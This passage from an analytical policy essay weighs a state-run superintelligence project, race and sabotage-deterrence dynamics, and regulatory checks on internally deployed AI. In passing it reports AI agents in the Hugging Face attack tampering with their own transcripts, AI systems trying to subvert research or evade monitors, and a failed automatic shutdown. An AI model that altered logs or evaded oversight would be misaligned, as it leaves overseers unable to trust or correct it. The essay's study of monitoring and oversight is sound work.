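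If both beliefs are true, three dangers follow. The first is war. If Chinese spies can get into an American project, China can keep pace with it, and the project gains little. If they can't, China may attack before the project is finished, because it expects to be at America's mercy afterwards. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand the stakes, which contradicts the second belief. The United States might hide its progress, which would be very hard. Or China might expect to win the race, but it would only expect that if the race were close, which would leave no time to work on safety.

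This dilemma leaves some middle ground, since spies might steal enough to reassure China but not enough to let it catch up. An attack is also far from certain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, although they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly fought the leader, but players in a game risk nothing by starting a war.

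The second danger, losing control of the AI, is harder for supporters of a race to answer because it would remain even if no rival attacked. An AI system able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower its owner's army. A sudden leap to a decisive advantage would probably come from AI improving AI, which would leave the least time to work out how to control the result.

The third danger is that whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army at home. This is a good argument against building superintelligence in a hurry, but a weaker one against having a government do it, because a company's chief executive would have the same power. Aschenbrenner uses nearly the same worry to argue for a state project.

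### Is restraint realistic?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one builds superintelligence, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives these last two numbers the other way round, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Their text describes the version given here.)

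Suppose a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so the state needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back.

But this depends on how much a state would value being the only one with superintelligence. If that is worth 9 instead of 2, p must be above 50 per cent. If it is worth more than 10, no amount of trust is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, found that the race to AGI could take that form. The disagreement is therefore about how bad victory would be for the winner. A country will be tempted to race if it expects to control its superintelligence and keep its democracy, but it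 has little reason to race if it expects to lose either.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government races. American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build. They would hold back if they thought war and tyranny added 15 points to the risk of building, or if inspections convinced them that the chance of China building one was only 5 per cent.

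Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to takes seriously the idea of cooperating with China or Russia on this, because the two countries have given the United States too little reason to trust them. The plan Harris and Harris propose instead includes operations to delay China's progress. They accept that these operations could lead to escalation, but argue that the present course could too.

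### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect states to interfere with one another's projects, but they hope to make the threat stabilising. If one state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its computers over the internet or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The prospect of such interference would deter every state from trying. Hendrycks et al. call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, consider it the strategy's most notable proposal.

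MAIM would work against a secret project only if rivals found out in time. A missile launch is unmistakable, but there is no agreed sign that a company or state is about to dominate the world with AI. If better software drives an intelligence explosion, satellite photographs may show nothing new. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a programme. A hidden project would therefore weaken deterrence, and its discovery would invite sabotage. Rivals who knew about the project but not how advanced it was might assume the worst, as with the missile gap.

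Harris and Harris point out that leaving AI to companies would not avoid this danger. They expect China to wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, then steal the model and sabotage the company's computers. That may be true, but a government takeover would make the purpose more obvious. China can believe that a company wants to sell chatbots and coding tools, but it would find that harder to believe of a guarded military site.

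*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Under AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, countries could still destroy one another's AI computers, but all AI research would be public. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence would be delayed until 2040. This is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's plan. Plan A would calm rivals who fear a hidden project, but if the agreement broke down, nobody would have a lead that gave them time for safety work.

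### Who would find the mistakes?

A classified project would also lose most of its independent critics. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and would discourage the United States and China from working together on safety. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the Manhattan Trap argument, adds that military secrecy would prevent the open research needed to solve hard technical problems.

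Critics have been useful in 2026. METR has caught mistakes in Anthropic's risk reports, and employees have warned the press about unreleased models. In a classified project, METR could see only what the project cleared it to see, and an employee who spoke to a journalist could go to prison.

The loss would be smaller than it first appears, though, because companies already withhold a lot. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people in companies and government that some developers use their policy teams to filter what officials learn, and that researchers who want to raise concerns with the government may not do so. In a state project, overseers could question the researchers directly. Harris and Harris also propose protecting whistleblowers and imposing a duty to report problems. A few officials might then learn more than they do now, while the public and most scientists learned less. This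 would be worthwhile only if the officials could understand what they heard and were free to act on it. Truman's first briefing on the atomic bomb went badly in this respect.

A government can also keep weapons secret while sharing the means of controlling them. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for making AI safe in the same way, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. This would be easier for knowledge that doesn't also make AI more capable, but it can be hard to tell which knowledge that is.

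### Keeping an advantage without taking over

A government may be able to stay ahead in AI without running the laboratories. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that a government would need to control the step in building AI that a rival would find hard to copy. The software that helps a model carry out long tasks is a poor candidate, since the author's start-up built an effective version with a few engineers in a few months. Advanced chips and huge computing clusters are much harder to copy. The reply also argues that most military technologies are unlike the atomic bomb in this respect.

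A government could restrict the sale of chips and leave research to companies. Chip restrictions would not stop a spy from copying a finished model, so the companies would still need to improve their security. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal favours close ties with the developers and rules that support innovation. He warns that government overreach could slow progress and reduce other countries' trust in American technology. However, his approach keeps several companies in the race, so each would still be under pressure to cut back on safety.

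RAND's 2026 strategy, called "Freedom of Action", starts from the fact that nobody knows which plan will turn out to be right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the five questions on which the choice depends:

- How soon will AI become too dangerous to be worth its benefits?
- Can people and very advanced AI live together stably?
- Can countries agree to restrain AI development?
- Can one country gain a decisive lead?
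- Can governments suppress dangerous projects at home or abroad?

Aschenbrenner's project resembles the option that RAND calls "dominance", in which the United States leads and holds others back. That option makes sense if the United States can gain and keep a decisive lead. If restraint is possible and danger is close, an agreement to stop looks better. RAND recommends investing now in measures that help in either case, such as safety research, ways to verify agreements, a clearer view of AI systems at home and abroad, and emergency plans.

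Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, take a similar view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would focus on avoiding disaster and making AI systems more resilient, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

These strategies are sensible if the options stay open, but some may not. Harris and Harris warn that secure data centres take years to plan and build, so a government that waits for proof that it needs one may get it too late. Companies meanwhile keep improving their models, so putting off the decision in practice lets them continue.

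### What the two governments are doing

American officials have talked about a new Manhattan Project but have done little to build one. The commission's recommendation was only advice. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Under the mission, the Department of Energy connects government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. But the mission's purpose is to use AI in science, and companies still build the most capable models.

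The largest sums are private too. Trump announced his support for the Stargate Project, a plan for new data centres, the day after he took office in January 2025. Its investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, according to AI Frontiers. Harris and Harris doubted that the government could afford to replace such investors. Large technology companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's annual discretionary spending.

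American policy has not consistently looked like a race either. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has also loosened export controls several times and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the United States was mostly following what RAND calls "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way. He compared it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

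China's position is harder to read. Harris and Harris described a Chinese investment of $275 billion as a possible first move towards a national superintelligence strategy. This was a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to finance the AI industry with one trillion yuan over five years, or about $137 billion at the ordinary exchange rate. Harris and Harris got the higher figure by adjusting for lower prices in China. Lending to a whole industry is also different from paying for one secret project. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 likewise concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services.

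Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China was not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that Americans, many of them in the technology industry, have almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. On the other side, Harris and Harris cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports because they might know state secrets, though that would be a reasonable precaution against theft even without a secret project.

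Public behaviour can't rule out a classified programme in either country. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a superintelligence project's energy use would reveal it, but they were picturing a new site. Companies have since built enormous data centres, so a government could now start by taking over computers that are already running. The first people to notice might be the companies' customers and staff.

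## What outside checks could work without spreading dangerous secrets?

Customers or staff who noticed a hidden project would need to tell somebody who could demand the evidence and act on it. As of December 2026, a few governments have some right to information about the AI that companies use only internally, but they have almost no way to check what the companies send them. Most proposals for fixing this would give outsiders more access to the research, and therefore to its secrets. So it matters both what the evidence from each check would show and who would see it.

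### What the law requires of systems that never leave the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main laws on advanced AI treat internal use. The table below adds the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, described in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

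| Law or framework | What it requires for internal systems | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, send the state a confidential summary every quarter, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state gets summaries without the underlying data, and nobody verifies them |
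| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027) | Much the same, but developers must also register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours | As in California, and there are no whistleblower protections |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that sign the code assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
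| US voluntary framework (June 2026) | Nothing binding. Developers can give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Access comes before a release, so a model that is never released may escape it |

The two state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither defines that phrase. SB 53's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would not apply to Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $7 billion but had no revenue at last report.

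The EU's law covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models would not qualify for the exemption, but nobody has tested this. Developers also decide for themselves which changes to a model are big enough to require a new assessment. If an internal system improved by 1 per cent a day, no single change would look important, but after a 90-day quarter the system would be about 2.4 times as good.

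Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025. The bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But officials would first have to know which company had a system worth asking about, and they would have few clues about a system used only inside the company. New York will have a register of developers, but it won't show the state which systems they are running.

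The US government has some power over the companies. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. But a developer may still use a model it has withdrawn from sale. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the June framework, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

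### What has changed since January

Illinois now has a similar law on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California has passed two more laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*. Companies know the most about their systems, so the law trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose evidence, which the government can check. Legislators can use the evidence to write better laws later. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows which rules would work, but so far the state has trusted companies much more than it has checked them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still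 has to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

The law required companies to report little about the accidents of summer 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's reporting threshold. The companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about these incidents.

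On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, to strengthen SB 53. It would require a risk assessment before internal use and place state-chosen evaluators inside the largest developers. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The strongest duties would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development, whatever their revenue, so well-funded start-ups with nothing to sell would no longer be exempt.

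AB 1 is not yet law, and Congress could override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced that bill.

### Measuring how far research is automated

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures that regulators could ask for if they want early warning. The measures are meant to detect an "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets.

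Some measures show how much work AI does. For example, a company could report what share of its research budget goes to computing instead of people, or how much of its computing power goes to running its own models. Other measures show how much a company relies on AI without checking it. A permission list would record what AI systems may do without human approval. A company could also tell an AI to sabotage experiments and count how often the company's monitors notice.

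The measures are most useful together. A fall in the number of researchers might only mean that a company is short of money. If AI is also making more of the high-stakes decisions, and staff later find more faults in the AI's work, the company is probably losing control of the research.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But totals hide little when there are few companies. If three developers report that AI takes part in 20, 30 and 70 per cent of their high-stakes decisions, and the government publishes the average, 40, the first developer can work out that its two rivals average 50. If there were only two developers, each could work out the other's exact figure.

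Companies would also produce most of the figures themselves. One of the 14 measures counts incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research. A company that looks harder will find more of these incidents, so a regulator that punished high counts would discourage companies from looking.

GovAI's September paper on the intelligence explosion proposes requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors. The reports would include how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, which would help outsiders estimate r, the returns to research effort. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A quarterly report would then cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace, so regulators would need some of these figures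 continuously.

### Inspectors, evaluators and whistleblowers

A resident inspector could compare a company's reports with what it does. US nuclear regulators already work this way, and their inspectors at power plants have access to live monitoring data. At an AI company, the inspector could check whether staff had switched on the safeguards described in the safety policy. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that GovAI authors Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often not deployed safeguards on internal systems.

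An inspector based at the company would answer to the regulator and could read secret material without taking copies away. But an inspector who works there for years may come to see things as the company does, and one without specialist knowledge may not understand the research well enough to notice what is missing.

Specialist evaluators with staff-like access could question researchers and run their own tests to find out whether a model evades its monitors or whether a reported speed-up is real. At present they work by agreement with the company, which is why METR had to leave its best evidence out of its assessment of Anthropic. If the state assigned the evaluators, as AB 1 proposes, a company couldn't dismiss them for finding something embarrassing. The law would also have to specify who decides on redactions, or a state evaluator could have to leave out its best evidence too.

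Both jobs get harder as AI takes over the research. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, compares the people in a fully automated company to a board of directors that has only AI employees and depends on them to explain what is happening. An inspector would depend on the same explanations. Logs are better evidence, but only if the AI can't alter them. According to GovAI, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Inspectors would therefore need copies of the logs on a system that the agents can't reach.

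Employees may know about things that a company hides from its inspectors. SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and protects some employees who go to the authorities. But it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have no protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees covered.

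Suppose again that each person who knows of a danger has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it within a year. If a thousand employees know and are willing to speak, exposure is almost certain. If only the 30 in protected jobs are willing, the chance is 26 per cent. Protecting every employee and contractor would be an inexpensive improvement, and it need not spread secrets if they can take their evidence to a regulator instead of a journalist. Protection would help less in a company where AI had replaced most of the people.

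### Watching the computers and ordering a halt

A regulator could learn a good deal about a project from its computers without seeing its code. Chip sales, power use and data-centre records could reveal a large undeclared project. A data-centre operator could also use its records to confirm that a job had stopped, which would help verify a pause.

But software can improve without new chips, so activity at the data centre might look normal during an intelligence explosion. The operator may also be unable to tell whether a company's coding agents are working for its customers or designing its next model. And if Byrnes is right that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system, this kind of monitoring would miss the project.

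A second California bill, SB 27, would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers may devote to recursive self-improvement and require independently verified monthly reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill would make developers wait before using a new model for AI research and could limit how fast capabilities grow. He endorses it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago.

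If the state caps the share of computing power a company can use for research, a company that doubles its chips may still double its research. Even if the number of chips stays the same, a cap only delays runaway development. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, all the doublings of software fit into 29 months. A cap that halved the chips available to AI researchers would make every doubling take twice as long, so the total would be 58 months. Each doubling would still be shorter than the last unless the state kept tightening the cap.

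GovAI lists other ways to constrain automated research. Governments could make safety measures a condition of further development, limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period, or require companies to run risky systems on isolated networks. They could also arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs. GovAI wants these measures ready in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

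*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), whose authors include researchers from Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China, is less demanding. It recommends that once AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development, developers should still understand how their systems are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse the company's computers, and quickly tell their home government about any catastrophic danger. Once AI could rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level, developers should also secure their software against theft. Telling one government spreads fewer secrets than publishing, but it relies on the developer to recognise the danger and on the government to respond well.

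These warnings help little unless someone can order a halt. In November a report for California's governor recommended giving the state that power in an emergency, and requiring companies to have verified procedures for shutting their models down (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). AB 1 would let the emergency services office issue such orders. The procedures need regular drills, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed in September. GovAI warns that a government could abuse this power to slow every company except a favoured one. A halt that expires after a few days unless a court renews it would reduce that risk, though judges would need secure access to the evidence.

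### An inspector finds that research has doubled in speed

Suppose a resident inspector learns that a company's AI research now runs twice as fast as it did a year ago, mostly because AI does more of the work. There has been no accident, so the rules on reporting incidents may not apply. The inspector must decide what to tell the regulator, and the regulator must then decide what rivals and the public should know.

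The company should tell the regulator about a speed-up within days and share nearly everything, including how it measured the speed-up, how uncertain the figure is, what might slow progress down, and what it plans to train next. Without these details, officials can't tell a one-time gain from the start of an intelligence explosion. But every official with access could leak the methods, and a regulator that stored the secrets of five companies would be worth more to a spy than any one company. Officials could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive material at the company and keeping only their conclusions, but that would make it harder for a second team to check their work.

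Rivals should learn nothing about the methods, but it is less clear whether they should learn that the company's pace has doubled. Suppose the company was three months ahead. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, while its rivals make six months' worth, so its lead grows to nine months. Rivals who hear of this may decide that the race is lost and relax. But disclosure can also intensify a close race, so they may skip their safety tests while they still have a chance. They would also learn that such a speed-up is possible, which is valuable even without the methods.

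If the regulator tells rival developers nothing, they may assume something worse than the truth. It could instead announce that a developer has crossed a threshold and that stricter rules now apply to everyone at the frontier. Rivals would probably guess which company it was, but they would have less to gain from hurrying because the same rules would bind them. Companies could also rely on the regulator instead of exchanging sensitive information directly, which could breach competition law.

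The public should learn the approximate speed-up, how the evaluators measured it, what safeguards were in place and what the regulator decided to do, but it doesn't need to know which techniques produced the speed-up. Publishing this could still alarm foreign governments and advertise the company to investors. Keeping it secret also creates a problem, because the speed-up could affect the company's share price, and the inspector and every official who knew would have inside information. A delay of a few weeks would give the regulator time to check the figure and impose precautions, but it would need a fixed deadline so that publication isn't put off for years.

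A second evaluator could review each redaction and publish how many protected dangerous methods and how many only spared the company embarrassment. Readers still couldn't check the finding themselves and would have to trust people who had seen more, but it would be harder for a company to withhold bad news by citing security.

### Capture, delay and developers abroad

Industry can weaken a law before inspections begin. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. AI companies also want to hire the people who understand AI well enough to regulate it. Of the 18 writers and advisers listed in *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the California office that receives SB 53 reports. These moves don't imply wrongdoing, but an inspector who hopes to work for a company next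 year has a reason to be lenient with it. A waiting period before taking such a job would be sensible, though it would make inspectors harder to recruit.

Critics also suspect that the largest companies welcome regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only frontier developers, which puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is a good answer as long as the thresholds stay high, but high thresholds would also let a small team with an unusually efficient method escape inspection.

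Checks also delay useful work. GovAI notes that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so regulators who slowed harmless research could delay those cures. If a company changed an internal model every day, a week-long assessment of each version would stop its work. It would be better to reassess the model after its total improvement passed a set level, so that small changes couldn't add up unnoticed, and to let the company keep using older versions in the meantime. The company would still lose time to any rival that had no inspector.

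That rival might be in another country, and New York's law, for example, covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated research and on ways to verify agreements. GovAI suggests starting with shared incident reports, which reveal less about a country's capabilities than inspections would. Governments have reason to exchange warnings about AI systems that escape control, even if they otherwise trust each other little, but much less reason to let foreign inspectors see their best models. The stronger checks are therefore likely to remain national for now.

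### Banning the goal

The strictest proposal would make a singularity project illegal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

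A ban has some advantages over inspection. Officials would not have to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough for a superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to do. American companies would also stop together, so none would fall behind a domestic rival.

*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would apply to systems that already exist. Choosing which precursors to ban is difficult because a broad list would forbid useful products, while a narrow one might not apply until a system was already too capable to control. The government would still need inspectors, whistleblowers and computer monitoring to find anyone who broke the law. Some developers might move abroad or work in secret, as Yudkowsky predicted in 2000, although the size of today's data centres makes that harder than he imagined.

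A narrower ban might avoid some of these problems. In November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a state proposal for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Under either measure, companies could keep selling their existing models. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers, so legislators would have to decide how much help from AI is too much. The California governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its successor "without human input". A company could avoid that definition by having one engineer approve each design without understanding it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* warns that there are still no clear criteria for meaningful human approval.
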